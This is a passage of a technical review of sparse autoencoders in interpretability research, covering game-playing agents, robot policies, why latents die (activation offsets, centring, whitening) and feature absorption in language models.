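In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the same layer of the Othello network with eight types of autoencoder, including plain ReLU, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK versions. Each had 8,192 latents, with an average of between 184 and 260 active. Despite this similar sparsity, their reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

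The network and the game were the same throughout, and a linear probe identified the contents of 99.4% of squares from that layer. The differences must therefore come from the autoencoders and how they were trained. A researcher with only the worst dictionary might wrongly conclude that the network represents about half the board. Finding the board in a dictionary is good evidence that the network represents it, but how much of the board appears depends heavily on the method.

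The range cannot be attributed to autoencoder type alone. Karvonen and colleagues trained five of the dictionaries on raw activations, while Cao and colleagues trained the other three on rescaled ones. Cao and colleagues also picked each dictionary for having close to 219 active latents, not for its score, and some types may do better at another sparsity.

Cao and colleagues also point out that no dictionary can score above 0.667 for coverage on Othello, because the evaluation code divides by 192 statements, three per square, but only 128 can count. If the 2024 score came from the same code, as their comparison implies, the best coverage of 0.52 was 78% of the maximum.

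They then used the dictionaries to detect illegal moves. They replaced one move in a recorded game with an illegal one and measured how far the activations shifted from each move to the next, since these shifts tend to be shorter after an illegal move. The AUC for telling illegal moves from legal ones was 0.68 with raw activations and 0.75 with Gated latents. But Gated was the best of eight dictionary types on the same 500 games, so this advantage is probably somewhat overstated. A probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94 from the raw activations, so the latents improved unsupervised detection, but it still missed much of the information in the activations.

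### Sokoban, where the raw units were enough

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. For *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.29-million-parameter agent on four-box puzzles for about 2 billion steps of reinforcement learning. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers, called channels, for every square of a 10-by-10 grid. They trained TopK autoencoders on these 32 numbers, with 16 to 64 times as many latents, and kept those that explained over 90% of the variance and had latents that looked interpretable.

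Of the seven interpretable latents listed from the last layer, one marks targets, another marks unsolved boxes and targets, and a third marks solved targets. The other four indicate the agent's next move. All the interpretable latents identified were "already embedded in individual channels", and the channels' F1 scores were comparable to or higher than the latents' scores.

| Property | Best channel, F1 | Latent, F1 |
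|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| Unsolved box or target | 0.928 | 0.907 |
| Solved target | 0.930 | 0.916 |
| Next move is left | 0.851 | 0.762 |
| Next move is right | 0.917 | 0.858 |

Latents scored 0.059 lower than channels on average across the four moves. The latent for moving left was more precise than the channel (0.961 against 0.855) but missed more of the moves (recall of 0.632 against 0.846). Linear probes that combined all 32 channels did about as well as single channels.

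If a network already stores each property in its own channel, the correct dictionary contains those channels. The autoencoder found several of them without labels, so these latents are clearly not artifacts. But someone who looked only at the dictionary might credit it with separating properties that the network had never mixed. A claim that a dictionary disentangles a network therefore needs a comparison with the raw units, scored in the same way.

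The comparison also shows that the method can inflate the number of features. One channel in the network is positive for unsolved boxes and targets and negative for solved ones. The dictionary uses two latents for the same information, so counting latents would give two features where the network has a single scale.

The architecture probably helps make the channels so clear. This type of recurrent network applies its nonlinearities and gates to each channel separately, so a channel is a natural place to store a property, unlike an axis of a transformer's residual stream. Thirty-two channels per square may also be enough for a game with so few kinds of object.

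But seven clear latents don't show that the agent has no superposition, because they don't include its plan, the main subject of the paper. Taufeeque and colleagues found the plan with a probe that predicts, for each square, which way a box will later move from it (F1 0.864). When they edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The probe read two sets of 32 numbers from all three layers, while each autoencoder received one set from one layer, so the autoencoders could easily have missed a plan spread across layers.

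### Leela Chess Zero and the Game of Hidden Rules

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions to guide a search through possible continuations. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, wanted latents for these plans. He paired each starting position with one later position from the network's preferred line and one from a worse line. The dictionary has two parts, common latents $c$ and differentiating latents $d$, and training adds the penalty

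$$\|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1,$$

where $+$ and $-$ mark the better and worse lines and $\odot$ multiplies the latents one by one. The first term pushes the common latents to be the same for both lines. The second discourages a differentiating latent from being active on both.

Poupart trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 latents, about 73 of them active at a time, on 200,000 sampled positions and tested it on another 20,000. He shows two latents that seem to concern the safety of pieces and threats by rooks, respectively, but he chose these examples by hand and doesn't report what share of the other latents can be interpreted. Other latents responded only to a particular square or line of play.

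The most direct test of the design gave a weak result. A classifier for telling better lines from worse ones had an F1 of 0.566 with the differentiating latents and 0.537 with the common ones. (According to the paper's text, the common latents did better, which contradicts its table.) Random guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally frequent. Training had rewarded the differentiating latents for separating the two, so this small advantage is little evidence that they represent plans. The penalty also creates the division into common and differentiating latents, and would do so in any network.

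Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a game with a simple hidden variable. The agent has to clear nine objects from a board by putting each into one of four buckets. One of two rules determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the agent is told only whether each move is accepted. The two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket, so a sensible strategy is to guess one rule and switch if the first move fails. The trained agent, a six-layer transformer, often does this.

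The autoencoder's loss has an unusual third term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat{h} - h\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1 + 0.1\,\|G(z) - \ell\|_2^2.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ contains the latents and $\ell$ contains the scores that the agent gives to its possible actions. $G$ is a linear function that must predict those scores from the latents, so training favours latents that correspond to actions.

Tan and colleagues then tested for eight concepts that together describe the agent's actions: the four shapes and four buckets it can choose. For each concept, they grouped all latents with a precision of at least 0.8 and checked whether any in the group fired. On 10,000 held-out samples, these groups detected 78.5% of the shape cases and all the bucket cases.

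Perfect recall for buckets is less impressive given that the bucket groups had a precision of only 0.513. If the agent used each bucket equally often, a group would fire on about 4,900 of the 10,000 samples, of which 2,500 would be correct. Combining many latents into a group accumulates their false alarms. The study also doesn't compare the latents with raw units or random directions. The activations come from the points where the agent produces its action, so the action would probably be accessible in them even without a sparse autoencoder.

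One latent fires when the agent begins an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time. This latent could represent trying out one rule, or just the combination of circle, bucket 1 and first move. A latent for the rule itself should fire for all four shapes once the feedback has revealed that rule, but the eight concepts don't test for this.

### Robot policies

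A vision-language-action model receives a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) studied three such models in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They ran OpenVLA on three sets of ten simulated tasks, with 20 starting states per task, and LingBot-VLA on 200 episodes of two tasks. For $\pi_{0.5}$, they recorded 400 simulated attempts plus 78 additional failures, and 41 attempts on a real robot.

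The list of concepts, such as "the bowl is grasped" or "the arm moves down next", was fixed in advance. A latent was named after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the latent fired, and if the latent fired in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The latent had to meet both thresholds again on held-out episodes, which guards against coincidental matches. A named latent may still fail to fire in up to 95% of the cases where its concept is true.

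In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 latents per task set kept a name for a coming movement, and between 13 and 28 kept one for the state of the arm or objects. No neuron, raw coordinate, random direction or latent from an untrained copy kept any name. Ahmed and colleagues present this as an answer to Swann and colleagues (2026), who had classed most latents in such models as memorised, meaning that they fire only in a few episodes or scenes, and had counted fewer than one in 200 OpenVLA latents as general. But each new dictionary has 16,384 latents, so even 59 named ones are only about one in 280. That share is too small to refute the earlier study, but it doesn't confirm it either, because unnamed latents might represent general concepts missing from the list.

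The other two models have a separate part, called the action expert, that produces the movements. Here the advantage of sparse autoencoders over raw units depends on what the researchers look for. The table counts concepts with at least one name that held up. Where a study counted the positive and negative directions of the raw coordinates separately, the table shows the better count.

| Model and activations | Latents | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
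|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA action expert, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA action expert, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 14 | 12 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, both parts | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ on a real robot, action expert, first step | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, last step | 5–8 | 1–2 | 0 |
| The same, last step, concepts true at every action token | 17–22 | 22–23 | 19–21 |

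The action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ refines random noise into a series of movements in ten steps. At the first step, raw coordinates match concepts but no latents do. For concepts that apply to every action token, such as an open hand, even random directions do about as well as latents. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that many directions in an action expert already track the action being generated, much as single channels did in the Sokoban agent. The dictionary is more useful for the robot's state, which is spread over many coordinates.

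In experiments on OpenVLA, researchers held one latent at 1.5 times its maximum throughout an attempt, from six to eight starting states per task set. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92. Holding other latents at the same multiple, or adding random directions of equal length, raised it by no more than 0.08, so general sensitivity to disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The ablation study of the forecasting model Chronos lacked this control.

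In $\pi_{0.5}$ the same intervention had the opposite effect. Keeping active a latent named for movement in the positive $x$ direction lowered the share of such steps from 0.36 to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random latents. Probes trained on labelled examples showed the same reversal, so the autoencoder did not cause it. A latent can predict a movement with over 90% precision and still push the robot in the opposite direction, so a name based on when it fires needs to be checked with an intervention.

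Both robot studies also used latents to predict failures. In simulation with $\pi_{0.5}$, a monitor using named latents had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.988 for one using raw activations. On the real robot, the main monitors' results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. When a language model described OpenVLA's failures from a record of which latents were active, it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases.

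Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten longer tasks and kept 95 runs for testing. They applied an autoencoder with 2,048 latents to the first layer, averaged over the image. Again the latents predicted failure about as well as the raw activations, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. While the robot could still recover, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.65, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The latents evidently preserve the information about failure, but neither study shows convincingly that they make prediction more accurate.

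Its possible advantage is that people can inspect the latents behind a warning. Of the 30 runs in which one latent was most active, 29 failed, and the robot often hovered almost motionless near an object. Rogers and colleagues had a model describe such latents from video, then tested 12 descriptions on new clips. The average AUC was 0.76, versus 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions.

Task difficulty may explain some of the link between latents and failure. OpenVLA succeeded in only 12% of attempts to put both moka pots on the stove, so a latent that only recognised that scene would be active mostly in failed attempts. This explanation is less likely for the latent with 29 failures, which was active in four tasks, but two other latents linked to failure have descriptions drawn only from the moka-pot task. Comparing successful and failed runs within each task would show whether the latents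 track the robot's mistakes or just the difficulty of the scene.

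## Why are most latents dead in some models and none in others?

Two dictionaries of the same size can differ greatly in how many usable directions they offer, depending on how many of their latents are dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with the same design and settings on language, vision, protein and genome models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules. (The paper's appendix gives 98% for another AlphaFold3 run, so the exact figure depends on the settings.)

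A model's domain alone can't explain its share of dead latents, because death rates varied just as much within a single model as between models. In ESM3, a protein language model, they ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, although all of these layers process the same proteins. A higher death rate in AlphaFold3 than in GPT-2 therefore doesn't show that AlphaFold3 contains fewer concepts, or that sparse autoencoders suit text better than proteins.

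### An offset shared by every input

Simon and colleagues attribute dead latents to a few coordinates of the activation that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one coordinate is about 1,000 for every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. The autoencoder starts with random encoder directions of length one. If a latent's direction has a weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate, that coordinate adds 10 to the latent's value before the ReLU, so the latent fires on every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts 10 instead, and the latent never fires. Only latents with a weight very close to zero fire on some inputs and not others.

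The same split works for any activations. With $w$ as the latent's encoder direction and $\mu$ as the average activation, the latent's starting value is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The shift, $w \cdot \mu$, is the same for every input, and the signal, $w \cdot (x - \mu)$, varies. Which of them dominates depends on the ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. If the layer in the example has 500 coordinates, $\gamma$ is about 45.

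Large shifts can kill latents in two ways. A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no input raises its value above zero. It is dead by TopK if its value is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest, because the latents with the biggest shifts fill those $k$ places on every input.

### Calculating the death rate

The starting directions are random, so Simon and colleagues could calculate how many latents should be dead before training begins. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the shift varies from latent to latent with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The signal of a typical latent varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The shift and the signal are both roughly normally distributed if $d$ is large and the activations have no extreme values.

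A latent needs only one input to lift it above zero. Among $N$ inputs, the largest signal should be about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 100,000 inputs in this study, $C$ is 4.26. A latent is therefore dead if its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shift cancels $\sqrt{d}$ and leaves

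$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is $\Phi(-4.26)$, or about one latent in 100,000. With $\gamma = 8$, it is $\Phi(-0.53)$, or about 30%. The fraction never exceeds 50%, because half of all random directions point towards the mean.

TopK sets a higher bar. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts almost fully determine the ranking, so a latent has to get close to the $k$-th largest shift. Among $n$ latents, that shift lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average, which gives

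$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. With $\gamma = 8$, the approximate dead rate is $\Phi(1.89)$, or about 97%, including the 30% of latents that are dead by ReLU. As $\gamma$ grows, the rate approaches $1 - k/n$, or 99.2%, where the same 64 latents fire on every input. The approximation is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

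### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic activations. Each activation was the sum of five out of 100 known directions, plus a constant in one coordinate. Increasing the constant produced more dead latents. So did reducing the variation around a fixed constant, which shows that the number of dead latents depends on the ratio of the constant to the variation.

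They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents, before any training, in 454 layers from 19 real models. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when both put the layers in the same order, was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. That is impressive for a formula with nothing fitted to the data, but the layers are not independent tests, because layers of the same model resemble each other and 47 of them came from ESM3.

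The result also depends on how one measures $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues first rescaled every activation to the same length. Without this step, the correlation across the layers of DINOv3-7B, the largest DINOv3 image model, was −0.61, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Rescaling is justified because multiplying an activation by a positive number multiplies the starting value of every latent equally, so it can't change which latents rank highest. But $\gamma$ calculated from a vision model's raw activations could be badly misleading.

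The formula tends to overestimate death by ReLU where the signals have heavy tails. In one ESM3 layer, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically about 8 standard deviations instead of 4.3. Rare inputs therefore activated latents that the formula counts as dead.

### Why training repairs the damage slowly

The encoder subtracts an offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$, from every activation. Setting this offset to the mean would remove the shift, and training does move it there, but often too slowly to help.

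A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights receive no gradient and it can recover only if something else changes. Latents that are dead because TopK never selects them recover fairly quickly. The latents that TopK always selects grow at first to reconstruct the mean and then shrink, which opens places among the top $k$. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 training steps. Latents that were dead because ReLU always set them to zero recovered only as the offset moved, and they stayed dead when Simon and colleagues froze it.

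The offset moves slowly for two reasons. Unlike the gradient on the offset, the gradient on an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, so live latents learn to reproduce a large mean long before the offset does. Once they have learned it, little error remains to move the offset. With $\gamma = 20$ and all other weights frozen, the offset covered 99% of the distance to the mean in about 120,000 steps. In normal training, it had covered only 87% after a million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

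Training also kills some latents that were alive. When the winning latents shrink, some of them fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of latents dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points, while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76. Most of the dictionary had moved from one kind of death to the other, so the total hardly changed.

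The absolute size of the mean also matters. AlphaFold3 and one ESM3 layer both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of their latents were dead at the start. After the same amount of training, the share was still 98% for AlphaFold3 but had dropped to 83% for ESM3. AlphaFold3's mean activation is about 160 times as long as the ESM3 layer's, so its offset had to move much further.

### What AuxK fixes

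The usual remedy for dead latents is AuxK, an additional loss term from Gao and colleagues. It takes the error that the autoencoder leaves, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and uses the highest-ranking dead latents, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of that error. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Latents that would otherwise receive no gradient now get one and can move towards something useful.

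In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, AuxK applies a ReLU to the dead latents, so a latent whose value is always negative still gets no gradient. AuxK didn't speed up learning of the offset either. It helped by keeping latents that were dead by TopK from falling below zero while the latents that TopK selected shrank. This prevented many deaths when $\gamma$ was between 10 and 20. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, most of the latents dead by ReLU had been dead from the start, and AuxK made little difference.

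Language models also have dead latents when researchers leave out the AuxK loss. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports that a standard autoencoder on three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B had 61% to 83% dead latents without AuxK and almost none with it. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead in a dictionary of two million for GPT-2 when they used no remedies. With AuxK, and with encoder directions that started parallel to the decoder directions, only 7% were dead in their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Their recipe also started the offset at the centre of the data, so a shared mean probably doesn't explain the 90%, but the size of the dictionary may.

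The number of latents active at a time, $k$, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained a dictionary of 9,216 latents on text embeddings from a Gemini model. At $k=64$, 29% of the latents were dead, compared with 4% at $k=256$. Adding AuxK at $k=64$ reduced the share to 0.4%.

### Centring the activations

If the mean causes latents to die, subtracting it before training should prevent this. Simon and colleagues did so by starting the offset at the centre of the activations, which adds no computation once training begins. Whitening goes further by also giving the activations equal variance in every direction.

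The table shows the percentage of latents that were dead before training. For each model, it uses the layer where centring worked least well.

| Model | Type | Untreated | Centred | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Language | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ModernBERT | Language | 67.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Image generation | 61.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | Vision | 74.6 | 23.5 | 0.0 |
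| AlphaFold3 | Protein structure | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| ESM3 | Protein | 98.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | Protein | 98.1 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| Evo 1 | Genome | 95.9 | 73.0 | 0.0 |

Even GPT-2 has a layer where a third of the latents start out dead, but training revives latents easily when $\gamma$ is low. In a middle layer of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, about 75% of latents were dead after ordinary training and 25% after training with AuxK. With centring, almost none were dead at any stage.

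The choice of centre matters too. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens have activations so large that they pull the mean far from the typical token. Subtracting the mean from the activations in one layer of the smaller DINOv3-B raised the share of dead latents from 57.6% to 91.7%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced the share to zero.

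Centring also improved what the ESM3 dictionaries contained. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 Swiss-Prot concepts had at least one latent with an F1 above 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Untreated | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary therefore found more concepts than an untreated one four times its size. (Simon and colleagues chose the 187 concepts because latents of the related model ESM-2 had matched them at least moderately well, so the counts don't show what share of Swiss-Prot is within reach.)

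Part of the gain probably comes from having more live latents. In a similar run, an untreated dictionary of 8,192 latents had only about 1,400 alive, fewer than a centred dictionary of 2,048 would have if nearly all of its latents were alive. But the number of live latents isn't the whole explanation, because rescaling activations to a common length reduced the dead share in ESM3 to about 20%, yet that dictionary found fewer concepts than the untreated one.

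Simon and colleagues also conclude that centring makes the surviving latents more monosemantic. On ESM3, it doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5 on Pach and colleagues' similarity-based Monosemanticity Score. But the number that scored above zero more than tripled, from about 1,500 to about 5,000, so the share of high scorers among them fell. Centring therefore gave the dictionary more good latents, but may not have made the average live latent any clearer.

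On DINOv3, almost no latents in the untreated dictionary had a meaningful score, while most in the centred one scored above zero. Scoring above zero is easy, though, because the score relied on a version of CLIP, which Filus and Pokuciński found rates even random images as fairly similar.

### Evo 1 and whitening

Centring largely failed to prevent dead latents in Evo 1, the predecessor of the genome model Evo 2. Even with centring, 73% of latents in its middle layer were dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. The activations have 4,096 coordinates, but four principal components capture 99% of their variance, so nearly all the variation in any latent's value comes from those components. The latents that line up best with them have the largest values on almost every input, and the rest never reach the top $k$. Such dominant components may also affect whether two training runs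 find the same latents.

Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is spread. If $p_i$ is the share that belongs to component $i$, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 4 when there are four equal components and close to 1 when a single component dominates. In the models that Simon and colleagues tested, centring left many latents dead when the effective rank was below about 2% of the number of coordinates. For Evo 1, the effective rank was 0.07% of that number.

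Whitening solves this problem by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. To test whether uneven variance was the cause, Simon and colleagues evened it out gradually. The number of dead latents in Evo 1 fell steadily and reached zero a little over halfway to full whitening. Rescaling each original coordinate separately left 49% of latents dead, because it doesn't remove the correlations between coordinates.

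The drawback of whitening is that every direction counts equally in the loss, even one with a thousandth of the variance of another, so the autoencoder may waste latents on noise. Whitening still seems to help in language models. When Saraswatula and Klindt (2025) tested it on SAEBench in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, the accuracy of classifiers that use a single latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809 for TopK autoencoders, though reconstruction got slightly worse.

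A milder form of the problem occurs inside language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and other models. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank equal to about 60% of their number of coordinates, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. (These percentages aren't comparable with the figure for Evo 1 because they use a slightly different formula.) Activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted the latents' starting directions to the components with the most variance and used an optimiser suited to sparse activity. In a dictionary of a million latents, this reduced the share of dead ones from 87% to below 1%.

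This restriction leaves the loss unchanged. In Evo 1, however, Simon and colleagues found that it reduced the number of dead latents only if all latents started within one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

### Real geometry, avoidable deaths

The outlying coordinates are a real property of the networks, and researchers have found them without using an autoencoder. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), written by the model's developers, reports that a few coordinates are very large for every image and every patch. They grew during training, and trying to suppress them at that stage made the model perform worse. Removing them from the finished model hardly affected its performance, so they probably carry little information about individual images.

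The dead latents result from how the autoencoder handles this geometry. Centring leaves AlphaFold3 unchanged but reduces the share of latents that start dead from 99% to 1%. The same autoencoder has few dead latents on GPT-2, so those caused by an offset aren't strictly an artifact of the method, but they aren't evidence of how many concepts a network represents either. Comparing with an untrained network could also mislead, because if outlying coordinates develop only during training, the trained network will have more dead latents whatever concepts it has learned.

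The method alone can also cause latents to die. A strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of the latents in a centred autoencoder for Stable Diffusion 3.5, although none were dead at the start. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found dead latents on synthetic data, where no network could have caused them. They became more common when only about 15 latents were active at a time, even with an extra loss to revive them. Some of these latents did fire, but too rarely to count as alive in the sample.

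Latents that fire on a large share of inputs, the opposite of dead ones, can arise in an uncentred autoencoder simply because their directions line up with the mean. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that many such latents in language models represent something real, such as a token's position in the text.

### Earlier comparisons between domains

These results weaken any comparison that treats dead latents as a sign of how a network works. For example, *Prisma* (2025), which presents a toolkit for interpreting vision models, studied CLIP. In deeper layers, it found fewer dead latents for the token that summarises the whole image and more for the image patches. *Prisma* interprets this as information moving from the patches to that token. That may be right, but a change in $\gamma$ from layer to layer could produce the same pattern.

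Some biological models have few dead latents. Kendiukhov subtracted the average activation before training dictionaries on the cell models Geneformer and scGPT, and 0.5% of Geneformer's latents and 0.2% of scGPT's were dead. He didn't train any dictionaries without this centring, so it isn't clear that centring was the reason so few were dead. These rates are too low for dead latents to explain why a larger share of Geneformer's latents than of scGPT's had an annotation.

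Comparisons that count how many known concepts a dictionary contains are more sensitive to $\gamma$. In ESM3, centring alone raised the count from 73 to 127 with the same layer, labels and number of latents. A difference in $\gamma$ could therefore explain all of a gap that size between a protein model and a language model, or between two protein models.

Dead latents probably don't explain the larger model's advantage in the study that compared ESM-2 versions with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Simon and colleagues didn't test the 8-million-parameter version, but in the layers they list for the others, the share of latents dead at the start rises with model size, from 82% with 35 million parameters to 92% with 650 million and 98% with 3 billion. If the study comparing the two sizes used uncentred dictionaries, dead latents would have lowered the larger model's count more, and its real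 advantage may be greater than the counts suggest.

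## Does feature splitting come from the data or from the sparsity objective?

Centring the activations gives a dictionary more live latents but doesn't determine what they represent. Latents in larger dictionaries tend to represent narrower concepts, and researchers disagree about why.

Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one, and they think the narrower latents are closer to the network's true features. They conjecture that a network has some ideal set of very specific features, many of them pointing in similar directions, and that a small dictionary merges the ones it has no room for. Part of their evidence is how the latents affect the network's output. One latent in their smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. In a larger dictionary, a narrower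 latent fires on "the" in texts about machine learning and raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The autoencoder receives no information about these effects, so the finer distinction probably exists in the network itself.

The rival explanation is that the sparsity objective creates narrow latents by combining general ones, because one combined latent adds less to the sparsity penalty than two simple ones. The clearest case is feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on the inputs that a more specific latent covers.

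### A worked example of absorption

Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" along a direction $p$ (the parent) and the word "short" along a direction $c$ (the child). The two directions are perpendicular and have length one. Every "short" starts with S, so its activation is $p + c$. Another S word, such as "sand", has the activation $p$ if we ignore everything specific to sand. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

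| | Separate dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $p$ and $c$ | $p$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Latents active on "sand" | $p$ at 1 | $p$ at 1 |
| Latents active on "short" | $p$ at 1 and $c$ at 1 | $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ at 1.41 |
| L1 penalty on "short", before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss and uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, but its "starts with S" latent must be inactive on "short". An ordinary encoder can produce this gap. With the encoder direction $p - c$, the latent is 1 on "sand" and $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 0$ on "short". Its strongest examples would all be S words, so someone reading them would have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

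Absorption depends on a hierarchy in the data. If the child sometimes occurred without the parent, the activation in those cases would be $c$ alone. The absorbing dictionary could reconstruct $c$ exactly only by subtracting $p$, which is impossible because latents can't be negative. Its best reconstruction would lose half of the squared length of $c$.

Absorption also depends on pressure towards sparsity. With $\lambda = 0$, both dictionaries have zero loss, so training doesn't favor either. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ can reconstruct "short" only by absorbing, while with $k = 2$ both dictionaries reconstruct it equally well. In a real dictionary, other latents can use the $k$ places, so freeing one usually improves reconstruction.

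### Absorption in real language models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested the role of the hierarchy on synthetic data. They built inputs by adding up four known perpendicular directions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and trained an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then made one rare feature occur only with the common one, still in 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stayed off whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent also included the common feature's direction. The other two latents still recovered their features perfectly. Both runs used the same sparsity penalty, so the hierarchy caused the change.

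Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for that model. One latent detects words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but does not fire on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" fires. Its direction is only slightly aligned with "starts with S" (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Deleting this latent badly damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Deleting everything except the part of its direction that points towards "starts with S" had no significant effect, so the model was using that absorbed part.

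To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that a linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the first-letter latents. A word counts as absorbed if deleting one other latent does far more damage than deleting any other, and if that latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such words divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. This rate probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction.

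Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including ones trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in dictionaries with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and more common when fewer latents were active at a time.

They measured splitting separately by checking whether a classifier gets noticeably better when it can use one more latent. For the letter L, two latents did much better than one because one covered the capital and the other the lowercase letter. Splitting was also more frequent in sparser dictionaries. The model and the text were the same throughout, so this difference comes from the autoencoder. However, the task favours absorption because the link between a word and its first letter has no exceptions. Many other hierarchies do have exceptions, so the rates for first letters may not apply to them.

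### Latents built from other latents

Absorption concerns a gap in the general latent, but Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether the specific latents are basic units. In their example of coloured shapes, six latents, one for each of three colours and three shapes, can describe every combination with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination (such as "blue square"), can do the same with only one active. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine if the autoencoder has room for them, even though they add no information. Unlike absorption, this preference doesn't require a hierarchy, since colour and shape can be independent.

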